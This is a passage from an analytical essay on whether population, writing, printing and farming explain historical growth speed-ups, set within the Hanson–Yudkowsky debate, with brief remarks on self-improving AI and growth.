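Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that the Tasmanians had lost technology as well as failing to invent it. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items. Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and sewn bark canoes. At one Tasmanian site, people left one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, and 3,000 years later they left one for every fifteen. Bone tools then disappeared from the record. Stone tools, meanwhile, became slightly finer.

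Henrich's explanation starts from the way people learn. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person they know, and most end up somewhat worse. A few, by luck or experiment, end up better, and the next generation copies them. In a large group, the best person is likely to be so far above average that skill rises in spite of the copying losses. In a small group it falls. His equation is:

average gain in skill = −loss + spread × (0.577 + ln N)

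Skill improves only if N, the number of people learning from one another, is above e^(loss / spread − 0.577), where "loss" is how far a typical copy falls short and "spread" is how much copies vary. This threshold is about 620 people for a skill whose loss is 7 times its spread, and about 1,670 for a harder skill whose loss is 8 times its spread. Henrich guessed that Tasmania had about 800 relevant learners, so on these numbers its people would have kept the first skill and gradually lost the second. This fits the archaeological record, in which stone tools improved while bone tools vanished.

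Under the equation, the answer to Yudkowsky's question depends on the group's starting size, rather than being a fixed "a hundred times" or "ten times". For the harder skill, raising N from 1,000 to 100,000 turns decline into progress. Raising it from 2,000 to 200,000 makes progress 27 times as fast, while raising it from 200,000 to 20 million only doubles the speed. Extra people matter most when a group is barely large enough to keep what it knows, and less as the group grows.

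Archaeologists dispute the Tasmanian evidence, and some have argued that the Tasmanians gave up certain tools because they no longer needed them. Henrich replied by pointing to Tierra del Fuego, which is colder and has similar food. People there made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process and fished with nets and spears. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and still had contact with groups to the north. The Tasmanians supposedly stopped eating fish about 3,800 years ago, but they may never have eaten it, because the early fish bones could have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich's argument doesn't depend on fishing, however.

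A more damaging objection is that Tasmania's complex technology may not have declined at all. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review which found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but went on to make more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes. By contrast, Henrich's model implies that the hardest skills should disappear first. The size of the Tasmanian population is also unknown. Nineteenth-century estimates for the period before European settlement ranged from 2,000 to 20,000.

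### Counting tools

Krist Vaesen and colleagues disputed the general theory in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argued that models such as Henrich's link population to technology only under implausible conditions, and that the predictions conflict with evidence from archaeology and recent societies. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) similarly objects that Henrich's model must assume implausibly high levels of skill.

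The result also depends on what "complex" means. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, reran such models using economist Herbert Simon's definition, in which a complex thing has many parts that affect one another. Population then mattered much less. A better hook improves a fishing line regardless of its other parts, but changing one part of a boat can make the other parts work worse, so improvements from different people don't simply add up.

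Comparisons of real societies give mixed results. The best-known study supporting the theory is *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, in which the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd compared fishing equipment on ten groups of Pacific islands around the time of European contact. They counted the tools and the parts in each tool. The science writer Matt Ridley explains that a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever as 16.

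Islands with more people had more tools, and more complicated ones, but the number of tools varied much less than population. Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds of fishing tool, while Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 kinds. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people but only five to six times as many kinds of tool, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.3 if nothing else differed. Counting kinds of tool misses improvements within each kind, so the true effect on knowledge could be larger. Tonga, which had a lot of contact with other islands, had 55 kinds with only 17,500 people.

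An earlier study by Mark Collard and colleagues covered twice as many groups, from several continents, and found no effect of population. Kline and Boyd objected that the study ignored contact between groups. A band of 200 foragers who regularly meet ten other bands can learn from 2,000 people, so the size of the band is the wrong measure of population.

Collard's team then studied 40 farming and herding societies. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports that larger populations had more tools, and tools with more parts, whether or not their food supply was risky. Risk seems to matter more among foragers. In *Tool use as adaptation*, the team reports that North American foragers in greater danger of running out of food had richer toolkits. A failed hunt matters more when there is nothing else to eat, so a specialised trap is worth making.

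More than two-thirds of the tests so far have failed to support an effect of population, according to a count by Collard's team that *Expanding the causal menu* quotes. But the tests don't all deserve equal weight, because a test that counts the wrong people can easily miss a real effect. The study of 40 farming and herding societies is the most relevant to a question about farming, and it supports Hanson more than Yudkowsky. However, it compares societies at one time, so it can't show whether larger populations or better tools came first, since better tools also let more people live on the same land.

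### Putting groups in a laboratory

Experiments avoid that problem because the researcher chooses the size of the group. Maxime Derex and colleagues published one in Nature in 2013. Players in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 learned to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net in a computer game, and could copy each other in later rounds. The larger groups lost less of what they had learned, improved on it more often and were more likely to keep both skills.

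This is good evidence that extra people can protect knowledge, which means a lower μ in the formula, but weaker evidence that they create it. *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that the experiment tested whether groups could maintain a technology of a given complexity, not whether technology became more complex.

*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reported the opposite pattern in a later experiment. Participants made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four people from the previous generation. Those with more people to learn from saw a greater variety of planes, including better ones. But the planes improved over the generations only when each person had a single example to copy, and even then they improved no more than when people practised alone. The researchers suspected that four examples were too much to remember at once.

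Neither experiment closely resembles village life. Sixteen players in a game don't represent a population, and someone learning to plough can watch a neighbour for years. But the paper plane experiment shows a limit missing from Henrich's equation, which is that a learner has to find and understand the best example available.

### Connections as well as numbers

Recent research has shifted its focus from population size to who learns from whom. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the same copying habits can lead to entirely different results in different networks.

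Derex and colleagues found in computer models that complex technology developed most readily in populations with an intermediate amount of contact, according to *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour*. Isolated groups lose ideas too easily, while people who all copy one another settle on the same solution early and stop trying alternatives.

*Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* describes a 2025 model with a similar trade-off. When everyone could learn from everyone, accumulated culture grew with the logarithm of population, so each tenfold rise in population added the same amount. Adding connections raised the highest level of development that people reached but steadily reduced the number of different things they invented. The average benefit to the group was greatest at an intermediate number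 of connections.

Other models give population a much bigger role. In *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, separate populations invent different things, and migration lets people combine them. Small differences in population then have disproportionately large effects, because each new idea can combine with many old ones. Some combinations also let the environment support more people, who then invent more. Whether extra people bring more or less than proportional progress depends largely on what the modeller assumes about combining ideas, so neither kind of model can answer the question without evidence from real inventions.

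Connections also matter much less if people copy at random. In *Characterizing the Interaction of Cultural Evolution Mechanisms in Experimental Social Networks* (2025), participants passed music to one another through networks of different shapes. The shape affected what kinds of music developed, but much less when participants couldn't choose what to pass on. What people already understand may matter as well. *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (2025) simulated populations of 25, 50 and 100. Populations built up more inventions when their members used general knowledge about which things go together than when they combined things blindly.

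These findings are closer to Yudkowsky's view than the older headcount models are, but they agree with him only in part. He treated poor communication as a reason to discount large populations. The newer models add that some separation can help, because a thousand villages that rarely communicate may try a thousand different things. Their efforts are wasted only if they all try the same thing or if nobody carries the good results elsewhere.

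### How far the two views conflict

Even if Yudkowsky was right about duplicated effort, growth would still have sped up by as much as Hanson claimed. In the illustrative formula, when population grows at a steady rate, knowledge eventually grows at λ times that rate. With Hanson's figures and a λ of 0.5, knowledge would have grown 0.00015% a year among hunters and 0.038% a year among farmers. Both rates are half those of population, so knowledge would still have grown about 250 times as fast among farmers as among hunters. The total gain would be smaller, since the 128-fold growth that Hanson gives for the farming era would become 11-fold growth in knowledge.

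If knowledge sped up by a very different factor from population, something besides the number of people must have changed, such as how much work they duplicated, how much they forgot or how many ideas each person had. Yudkowsky thought something had, and named specialists and writing. But population affects these too, so much of the question of how knowledge accumulates is about how having more people helps. A city can support a full-time metalworker, which a village of fifty can't. People who live close together hear of each other's discoveries sooner, and a skill that many people practise is less likely to die out.

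In the *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* discussion, Michael Vassar raised a case that seems to fit neither view. Nomads were few and mostly unspecialised, but he credited them with major contributions, including riding, stirrups and high-quality bows. Hanson suggested that nomads who lived by raiding farmers were specialised warriors. Vassar answered that many nomads lived mainly by herding. Contact may explain their contributions better than either view, since people who move between distant settlements can carry ideas from one to another.

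Hanson and Yudkowsky still disagreed about what drove farming's speed-up. Hanson thought specialisation was a more promising main cause than writing, but "still hard to see". If useful techniques accumulated much faster in the first few thousand years of farming, when almost everyone grew food, the extra farmers and their fields were probably enough to explain the speed-up. If techniques began to accumulate faster only after towns fed full-time craftsmen, Yudkowsky's account is better. Testing this would require comparing two farming populations of similar size, one with specialists and one without. Such pairs are hard to find because places with enough people to support specialists usually had them.

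## Did writing speed up growth?

Yudkowsky thought farming mattered because it led to specialists and writing. The effect of writing is easier to test than the effect of specialists, because the earliest examples of writing are on clay and archaeologists can date them. Hanson thought history already counted against the idea that writing sped up growth.

In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, Hanson sorted the inventions in Yudkowsky's posts into three ranks. The top rank covers changes in what does the inventing, from natural selection to human brains with culture, and perhaps later to an AI that can redesign itself. The second covers improvements in how that inventor works, such as sex in biology, and writing and science among people. The third covers practical inventions that lead to other inventions, and farming seems to belong there. If the ranking is right, Hanson argued, growth should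 speed up most with inventions of the top rank, much less with those of the second, and less still with those of the third.

History did not look like that to Hanson. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry had raised growth by similar factors, though only the first belongs in the top rank. He thought Yudkowsky credited the second speed-up to writing and the third to scientific thinking, and he rejected both explanations. People had thought scientifically in many times and places without getting much use out of it. Hanson agreed that writing had arrived at roughly the same time as farming, but he found it implausible that writing had caused farming rather than the other way round, since "few could write and what they wrote didn't help farming much."

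Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he was being "a bit over-interpreted". He said farming hadn't crossed his mind when he was thinking of major innovations, and he then set out a sequence in which farming comes early and writing comes last. He had never held that writing caused farming. Hanson answered by quoting Yudkowsky's statements that after inventions such as sex or science "everything proceeds faster from there", and that writing and science "structure the course of human history". Hanson asked why we should worry that a future improvement in thinking would cause a speed-up if the past speed-ups had nothing to do with better ways of thinking.

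Yudkowsky argued in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that writing helped to speed up history. If it did, growth or the accumulation of knowledge should have picked up once people could write.

### What population figures can show

By Hanson's fitted curve, the farming economy became as large as the hunting one around 4900 BC, about 1,500 years before the first writing on tablets at Uruk. Writing therefore can't have started the farming mode, though it could have added to growth later.

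Kremer's figures show little sign that writing sped up growth. World population grew 0.03% a year between 5000 and 4000 BC, 0.07% over the next thousand years and 0.06% over the two thousand after that, so the rise came mostly before writing. Growth did reach 0.12% between 1000 BC and AD 1. The alphabet, which the Phoenicians were using by about 1000 BC, is a possible explanation, but growth fell to 0.04% over the next thousand years even though the alphabet was still in use.

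These numbers are mostly guesses, and even good estimates could easily miss the effect of writing because so few people lived near anyone who could write. Suppose a tenth of the world's people lived in states with writing, and writing raised their growth rate by half, from 0.076% to 0.114% a year. After a thousand years, the world would have about 5% more people than it would have had without writing, which is far too small a difference to detect in these estimates.

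But a jump as large as the one Hanson attributes to farming would be hard to miss. If writing had made that tenth grow even ten times as fast, their numbers would have multiplied about 2,000-fold in a thousand years. So the figures rule out a huge and immediate effect of writing on population, but not a moderate one.

### Accounts before books

Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan (2024) describe in *Writing and the State* how bookkeeping turned into writing in Mesopotamia. On this account, which some scholars dispute, people began with small clay tokens that stood for quantities of goods. Later they enclosed the tokens in hollow clay balls and rolled a carved seal over the outside. Because this hid the tokens, some officials also pressed them into the ball's surface. Those marks made the tokens unnecessary, and people eventually flattened the empty balls into tablets. A tablet might show a number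 and a sign for the thing counted.

Around 3300 BC, scribes at Uruk began to list people as well as goods, and to combine many transactions in one document. Between 3,000 and 5,000 of their early texts survive. Nearly all are administrative, and the main exceptions are lists of words. Elsewhere, the Maya and Aztecs wrote about their rulers' rank and achievements, and Egyptians put ceremonial writing in royal tombs, but none of these uses, or the ones at Uruk, passed on a technique.

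Only the ruler's officials could read, and only scribes with years of training could write. Merchants and others outside the elite began to use writing after 2000 BC, some 1,300 years after the first tablets. The earliest coherent texts date from 2600 BC, so even a scribe could hardly have explained a method in writing much before then. Medical and scientific writing came later than accounting records.

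Hanson's remark therefore holds up well for about the first thousand years, if "help farming" means teaching farmers. But a farmer who can't read may still benefit from living near someone who keeps accounts. An official with records of last year's seed, workers and harvest can plan the next year's work over a larger area. According to one estimate that Benati and colleagues cite, tablets from the second phase of writing at Uruk reflect about ten times as much farming as those from the first. Some of that increase may only reflect scribes recording more of the farming that was already happening.

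### Did writing help to build states?

If written accounts helped farmers by improving administration, places that adopted writing should have become better organised. Benati and colleagues followed 32 early city-states and towns in Mesopotamia and western Iran at 50-year intervals from 3450 to 2900 BC. Nobody knows what these places collected in taxes, so the team used archaeological finds to judge how organised they were: public buildings, city walls, metal weapons, seals that depict officials or organised work, and images of a priest-king.

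Places with writing had more and larger public buildings, and more signs of a bureaucracy with several levels. The results were similar when the team compared writing with conditions in the same place fifty years later. Walls and weapons were associated with the simpler number tablets that came before writing, so writing doesn't seem to have made these states stronger in war.

Most of these links disappeared once Benati and colleagues controlled for who ruled each place. Only the link between the seals and writing remained. Writing spread to places run by religious elites, and neither a place's size nor its distance from Uruk predicted whether it adopted writing. Benati and colleagues suggest that temples adopted writing and that writing then strengthened them. But the data would look much the same if temples had put up large buildings and kept written accounts for separate reasons. It is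 hard to tell which explanation is right from 32 places, chosen partly because archaeologists had excavated them well.

In a 2021 comparison of societies around the world, the political scientist David Stasavage found that writing affected whether a society formed a state about as much as having land suited to cereals did. However, most descriptions in the sample he used date from between AD 1800 and 1950, so they are indirect evidence about Mesopotamia.

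Such comparisons also have to account for the resemblance between related peoples, because a hundred societies that share a few common ancestors aren't a hundred independent cases. Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, addressed this by placing societies on a family tree of the world's languages. They then estimated how readily a society gained one trait along the tree's branches, depending on whether it already had another. The rates in the table have no everyday unit, so only the comparison within each row matters.

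| Change | Other trait | Rate without it | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting writing | Taxes | 0 | 0.06 |
| Adopting writing | A state | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Becoming a state | Writing | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Becoming a state | Intensive farming | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Taking up intensive farming | A state | 0.05 | 0.31 |

Writing and states seem to have made each other more likely. A society with writing was roughly eight times as likely to become a state, and a state was roughly fifteen times as likely to adopt writing. In the model, states never lost writing once they had it.

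The last row suggests that writing could have raised harvests indirectly. States were about six times as likely to take up intensive farming, which here means irrigation, or methods such as fertiliser and crop rotation that shorten the time a field lies unused. If writing helped to build states, and states got more food from the same land, then writing increased the number of people the land could support. By itself that would be a level effect, and growth would fall back once all the suitable land was farmed this way.

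These rates may be unreliable, partly because Opie and Atkinson had tax data for only 83 societies. People have also invented writing independently only five or six times, so nearly every society with writing copied it from another, often one that spoke an unrelated language. A model in which traits pass down a language tree isn't well suited to such borrowing. When Opie and Atkinson reran the analysis assuming that none of the ten largest language families had writing at its root, the pattern remained, but the link between taxes and writing was weaker.

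### Information thresholds

Some researchers make the stronger claim that societies can grow only so far until they get better at handling information. In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (2020), Shin, Price and colleagues used Seshat, a database of past societies. Their sample had 414 observations of 285 societies in 30 regions, from early farming villages to societies just before industrialization. Each observation had nine scores. Four measured scale: population, territory, the size of the capital and the number of levels in the hierarchy. The other five covered government, infrastructure, writing, types of text, and money.

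Societies with a high score on one measure usually had high scores on the rest, and a single combined score captured 77% of the variation. Shin and colleagues then looked at which scores rose fastest at each level of the combined score. Scale rose fastest among the simplest societies, then writing, texts and money in the middle range, then scale again among the most complex. They named the two turning points the Scale Threshold and the Information Threshold. They suggest that a growing society reaches a size it can't manage with the records it has, and grows further only after improving them. In *Social Scale and Collective Computation*, Kohler, Bird and Wolpert go further and describe growth beyond the second threshold as more or less unlimited.

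"Scale" here mostly means the size of a single state, not what Hanson means by growth, so this does little to support Yudkowsky. If one kingdom of 100,000 people conquers another of the same size, the surviving kingdom doubles in scale, but the world has no more people than before, and possibly fewer. Better records may explain why empires got larger without explaining why the world's population grew.

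The pattern is also weak. It comes from the part of the data that the combined score leaves out, and the measure that Shin and colleagues used to detect it accounts for about 6% of the variation. They drew their main conclusions from looking at graphs rather than from a formal test. One of their own examples also fits poorly. The Kansai region of Japan was just short of the Information Threshold in AD 400 and past it by 500, but a Chinese-style script, a treasury and a law code arrived only in the next century.

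### States that kept records without writing

One reader of Hanson's 2008 post argued that large-scale civilisation was impossible without writing, because nobody could run a dozen cities by word of mouth. Another cited the Inca, who ran a large empire without writing, as a counterexample.

The Inca kept records on quipus, sets of knotted cords. Most of the information on them seems to be numerical, though some scholars think they also recorded language. In the sample that Shin and colleagues used, the Inca heartland around Cuzco is the only part of the Americas to cross the Information Threshold, and it crossed with very low scores for information. The sample leaves out the Maya and the Aztecs, so Cuzco may have been less unusual than it appears. The Asante of West Africa also built a large state without developing writing, and 6 of the 27 states for which Opie and Atkinson had data on writing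 lacked it.

So a large state didn't need a script, though it may still have needed some way to record who owed what, such as knots, tokens or number tablets. Basu and Waymire argue in *Recordkeeping and Human Evolution* that everyone in a small band remembers who has repaid a favour, but people who trade with strangers can't rely on memory, and a lasting record gives them some grounds for trust. In *Memory, transaction records, and The Wealth of Nations* (2009), Basu, Kirk and Waymire tested this idea on ethnographic data and found that societies that recorded transactions had more trade between strangers and more division of labour.

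In Yudkowsky's chain, farming led separately to debt records and to specialists. If Basu and colleagues are right, debt records also helped to create the specialists, since a full-time potter depends on many people paying as promised. Their data can't rule out the reverse, that specialists started keeping records because they needed to trade. Either way, the useful step seems to have been keeping accounts, which people in Mesopotamia did long before they could write full sentences.

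The Inca are a weaker test of how writing affects knowledge. Their knotted cords, called quipus, could record how many llamas a village owed, but as far as anyone can tell, they couldn't record instructions that a stranger could follow to cast bronze. The Spanish conquest also ended the empire, so nobody knows whether an empire run on quipus would eventually have reached a limit that writing could have overcome.

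### What printing did for cities

Printing is a similar but better-documented change. Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz, Germany, around 1450, and book prices fell by about two-thirds over the next fifty years. But economists had found no effect on national productivity or income. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, looked at cities instead.

By 1500, printers had set up presses in 205 European cities. Dittmar compared how these cities later grew with how similar cities without a press did, controlling for population, universities, ports, navigable rivers, political capitals and the security of property. Between 1400 and 1500, the cities that were getting presses grew no faster than the others, within the margin of error. After 1500, they grew faster. The percentages below are calculated from his estimates.

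| Period | Extra population in cities with an early press |
|---|---|
| 1500–1600 | 21% |
| 1500–1700 | 30% |
| 1500–1800 | 35% |

Most of the gap between cities with early presses and other cities opened in the first century. If early presses had permanently raised a city's growth rate by as much as they did before 1600, the gap would have reached about 77% by 1800. The effect looks more like a one-time gain than a lasting increase in the growth rate. However, other cities acquired presses after 1500, which would have narrowed the gap even if printing was still speeding up growth everywhere.

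Printers may have chosen cities that were about to grow anyway, so Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz to estimate the effect of having a press. The method of casting metal type was a trade secret, and most early printers had learned it from Gutenberg's circle, so cities closer to Mainz were more likely to have a press by 1500. Distance from Mainz had no clear relationship with growth before then. When he used only the differences in adoption that distance could explain, a press raised a city's population in 1600 by 78%. Distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg showed no such effect.

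The 78% figure is very uncertain, with a margin of error from about 1% to more than 200%. Depending on the estimate, printing accounts for 18% or 68% of the growth of European cities in the sixteenth century. Dittmar suggests that the second estimate may be larger because whether a city had a press is a crude measure of how much it benefited from printing.

Nearly all the benefit went to ports. Port cities with an early press ended the century about four times as large as they would otherwise have been, although the comparison included only 16 such ports. Inland, the gain was about 10%, too small to distinguish from zero. Dittmar explains the difference by arguing that merchants profited most from what the presses produced. The first known printed mathematics book, from Treviso in 1478, taught commercial arithmetic, and the first published description of double-entry bookkeeping followed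 in 1494. Printers issued hundreds of manuals for merchants between 1480 and 1550. As with the tablets of Uruk, much of the early economic benefit seems to have come from better accounts.

Print did less for industrial techniques, which spread mainly when skilled workers moved. Even the printers' own method of casting type did not appear in a book until 1540, ninety years after Gutenberg.

### Why growing cities need not mean faster growth

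More people died in early modern cities than were born there, so cities grew by attracting migrants. A printing press that made a city more attractive could therefore enlarge it just by drawing people from the surrounding villages.

In a hypothetical country of a million people, 900,000 live in villages and 50,000 in each of two cities. If one city gets a printing press and attracts 10,000 villagers, it grows by 20%, but the country still has a million people. If a city dweller produces 50% more than a villager, the country's output rises by about 0.5%. That is a fortieth of the city's percentage growth, and too small for historians to detect in sixteenth-century records. Because city life was deadlier, the total population might even fall.

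Dittmar's shares of 18% and 68% assume that presses in some cities did not slow the growth of others. He found evidence for this, but the evidence covers only other cities and not the countryside, where many of the migrants came from.

Comparisons between countries don't suggest a large overall effect either. By 1500, printers had reached 16% of the German cities in his data, 14% of the Italian ones and 2% of the English ones, yet Britain industrialized first. Philippon estimates that productivity in Britain did not grow from 1550 to 1650, when printing was already well established. The Chinese printed from carved blocks for centuries before Gutenberg. Stasavage and two colleagues argue that Chinese rulers used printing to recruit a large bureaucracy from a wide pool of talent. This may have improved how the state was run, but it did not start an industrial revolution.

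The best study of an invention for spreading ideas has found large local effects but leaves the overall effect on growth unknown. This doesn't show that the overall effect was zero, since economists also failed to find productivity gains from computers until the mid-1990s.

### Output and knowledge

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whose work Dittmar discusses, considers printing one of the most important inventions for making existing knowledge easier to access, but thinks its effect on total output was small. Both can be true, and writing may also have made knowledge easier to access without raising total output much.

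Early writing most likely raised output only indirectly and to a limited extent. Scribes helped officials manage more land and labour, the states they served took up more intensive farming, and the land fed more people. The Inca achieved something similar with knotted cords instead of writing. Population figures are too rough to confirm that writing had this effect or to show how much it added, but they rule out anything close to a 250-fold speed-up.

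These studies offer hardly any direct evidence about knowledge, because they count buildings, states and city-dwellers rather than ideas. The knowledge formula, in which people have new ideas each year and forget some old ones, suggests what to expect. Writing slows forgetting, but only for what people write down. If scribes record 5% of new ideas and halve the rate at which people forget those, the total stock of ideas eventually rises by 5%. If they record everything, the stock doubles. For most of its first thousand years, writing was much closer to the first case, and old records such as barley accounts are of little use to inventors.

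The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe argued that writing let clerks develop arithmetic, geometry and astronomy, all of which are hard to advance without records. For example, an astronomer who wants to predict eclipses needs observations from before he was born. Writing may have changed the rate of progress in these few fields as much as Yudkowsky supposed, while making little difference to how much food anyone grew.

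Yudkowsky could therefore be right that writing was a major invention for cumulative thought, even if Hanson is right that it barely shows up in growth. But that makes writing a poor precedent for a sudden jump. If better ways of keeping ideas can take thousands of years to affect output, anyone who expects a self-improving AI to transform the economy quickly needs a reason that didn't apply to writing, such as the speed at which the AI could use its own discoveries.

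## Can a speed-up be traced to a single invention?

Writing came too late to start the farming speed-up, and farming itself doesn't appear to have been a single lucky invention. People took it up independently at least six to ten times (Lenton and Scheffer, 2024, *Spread of the cycles*), all within the 12,000 years or so since the last ice age, although modern humans are more than 200,000 years old. If farming had depended on a discovery that people make once in a few hundred thousand years, they would hardly have made it six times in that period. Something must have made farming more likely in many places at once. Possible causes include a warmer climate, denser populations and a growing knowledge of plants, none of which is an invention.

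### Why people farmed when foraging paid better

Early farmers often got fewer calories for their effort than foragers did, which makes the spread of farming puzzling. Lenton and Scheffer explain it by crowding. Each extra forager finds less food because others have already taken the best nuts and game, while each extra farmer gets about as much as the last, as long as there is spare land.

Suppose that in a valley of 200 people, another hour of foraging brings in 1,600 calories, and that this falls by 200 for every 100 people added. An hour of farming always brings in 1,000. Foraging yields more until the valley holds 500 people, and after that, people put extra work into fields. If the population falls back to 400, people can abandon the fields, and some societies did return to foraging. But if the valley has grown to 900 people and wild food can feed at most 700, they can't all go back,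 which Lenton and Scheffer call a ratchet.

On this account, farming could take over without a new discovery. People could have known for generations that seeds grow into plants, and started to sow in earnest only when their population grew too large to live on wild food.

Northern China shows how late the gains could come. Stevens, Zhuang and Fuller (2024), in *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement*, date the domestication of two kinds of millet there to between 8300 and 4300 BC. Over that time the plants stopped shedding their seeds before harvest and grew larger grains and fuller heads. Stevens and colleagues estimate that domestication raised the yield of foxtail millet by 1,180% and of broomcorn millet by 546%. The figures are rough because the researchers used estimates for rice where they had no measurements for millet.

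The foxtail gain averages about 0.06% a year over four thousand years. Hanson's farmers multiplied at 0.076% a year, so slowly improving seed could account for much of a growth rate like that while the improvement lasted, without any single invention. This evidence comes from one crop in one region.

The population grew less evenly than that. Radiocarbon dates from part of the region suggest growth between 6000 and 5600 BC, a decline from about 5400 to 4400 BC, and rapid growth from 3500 to 3000 BC. The largest settlements covered 10 to 12 hectares before 5000 BC and hundreds of hectares by 2500–2000 BC. Stevens and colleagues conclude that most of the growth came from improvements to crops and animals after domestication. The rapid growth after 3500 BC started nearly 5,000 years after domestication began, and by then people were also more firmly settled in villages and had pigs that ate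 millet.

### What Hanson counts as one cause

Hanson could accept all of this, because he uses "farming" as a name for whatever common cause produced the speed-up at about that time. If several innovations appeared together, he infers that they had a single cause. The claim that farming caused the speed-up is then true by definition, but evidence can still test whether there was only one cause.

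In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson (2022) uses "meta-innovation" for an improvement in how people try new things and spread the ones that work. He argues that each great speed-up was so short that "one final key meta-innovation" probably caused it, though several others may have had to come first.

Inferring a single cause from a short transition is reasonable if the necessary steps arrive independently. If two inventions each turn up by chance about once in 200,000 years, the second has only about a 1.5% chance of following the first within 3,000 years. But if the first invention makes the second more likely, the two will often arrive close together, and a short transition is no longer a sign of a single cause. Crediting the last step also seems arbitrary. If growth needs domesticated crops, stored food and permanent villages, whichever arrives last will look like the cause,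 and that may differ by region.

Hanson's guess about the cause has changed too. In 2008 he thought people had slowly learned enough about plants and animals to stay in one place. By 2022 he was suggesting, "plausibly, though hardly surely", that denser and more settled populations had joined separate networks of travel, trade and conquest into one. He now thinks all the great speed-ups came from better ways of spreading innovations rather than creating them. This view is closer to Yudkowsky's interest in trade and writing than to the idea that growth sped up because of a new way of getting food.

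Networks can join up abruptly even if people add links slowly. If thousands of villages have trade links between random pairs, and the average village has less than one link, news from most villages reaches only a few others. At an average of 1.1 links per village, about 18% of all villages belong to one connected group, and at 1.5 links about 58% do, but no particular link is responsible for the change.

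### Yudkowsky's cascade

Yudkowsky set out his version of the sequence in five steps:

1. Evolution gives people language, an understanding of cause and effect, and the ability to plan far ahead.
2. People work out that sowing seed makes plants grow, and tell their friends and children.
3. In some areas, a hundred times as many people live by farming, though they eat worse than foragers.
4. Surplus food leads to tax collectors, governments, cities and full-time specialists.
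5. People in cities invent writing.

He saw no direct gain for cumulative thought in step 2. Step 3 added many more minds, though the poor diet may have left each slightly worse off. Hanson credits the last innovation needed, while Yudkowsky is interested in an early one that led to others.

A cascade can look like a jump in the historical record even if nobody works harder. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky describes it as falling up the stairs while "walking at a constant rate". His main example is the human brain. He guesses that our ancestors' skill at modelling one another led to language, language led to politics, and politics rewarded people who could outwit others. Natural selection did not speed up, but each change opened the way to another.

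The later steps of the farming cascade also reinforced earlier ones. Lenton and Scheffer cite an estimate that farming states had three times the population density of farming regions outside states, so the formation of states (step 4) further increased population density (step 3). But the cascade did not always lead to writing, since the Inca had cities and specialists but no script.

Yudkowsky admitted that which inventions will cascade is very hard to predict. He explained farming with hindsight, and almost any sequence of inventions looks like a chain to someone who already knows what came next. His account would be more convincing if it also explained why some farming societies went no further than villages.

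### How growth can jump without a sudden event

Growth can appear to jump even if nothing new happens. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano imagined total food as the sum of "food we make" and "food we find". The food people find hardly changes over the long run, while the food they make grows steadily from almost nothing. Growth in the total speeds up only once farming supplies a large share of it, as in Hanson's sum of exponentials.

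Hanson's rates show how long the change takes. Hunting doubles every 224,000 years and farming every 909. When farming is 10% of the total, it is a ninth the size of hunting, and when it is 90%, it is nine times the size. Farming must therefore grow 81-fold relative to hunting:

- hunting's growth rate: 0.693 / 224,000 = 0.0000031
- farming's growth rate: 0.693 / 909 = 0.0007625
- time needed: ln(81) / (0.0007625 − 0.0000031) ≈ 5,800 years

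If farming and hunting are simply added together, farming's weight in total growth takes 5,800 years to go from 10% to 90%. In Hanson's CES formula, the two modes compete, and the larger one counts for more than its size alone would suggest. With his power of 2.4, farming only has to grow about sixfold relative to hunting for the same change, which takes 5,800 / 2.4, or about 2,400 years. The table uses his date of 4856 BC as the halfway point and rounds to the nearest fifty years.

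| Farming's weight | Total growth a year | Date, simple sum | Date, CES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.008% | 7750 BC | 6050 BC |
| 50% | 0.038% | 4850 BC | 4850 BC |
| 90% | 0.069% | 1950 BC | 3650 BC |

Total growth becomes almost nine times as fast, although farming grows at a constant 0.076% a year. Even the quicker version of this speed-up takes nearly a hundred generations, which is sudden only compared with an economy that took 224,000 years to double.

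Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI. If an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two, it adds about five percentage points to total annual growth once it makes up a tenth of the economy.

The two-sector account explains the shape of a speed-up, but not why a fast-growing sector existed or why it kept growing. Hanson noted that fast-growing parts of an economy almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. Some early farming populations leveled off or shrank. The account therefore depends on the farming sector having doubled roughly every 909 years for thousands of years, which is the least certain part of the evidence.

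Hanson argues that a faster mode cannot begin until the economy reaches a minimum scale, meaning that it is large, dense or advanced enough. In another version of the idea, every person has a small chance of discovering the new mode, so the discovery tends to come sooner in a larger economy. If the discovery takes 100 billion person-years on average, a world of 100,000 people would need a million years, and a world of 4 million would need 25,000. Farming began separately six to ten times, which fits either version better than it fits one rare insight.

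Yudkowsky's example of the first nuclear reactor illustrates such a threshold, though he offered it as a loose analogy for self-improving AI. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. When an atom splits, it releases particles that can split others. With 56 layers, each split led to slightly less than one more on average, so the reaction died out. Adding a 57th layer, which was like the others, raised that average to 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes.

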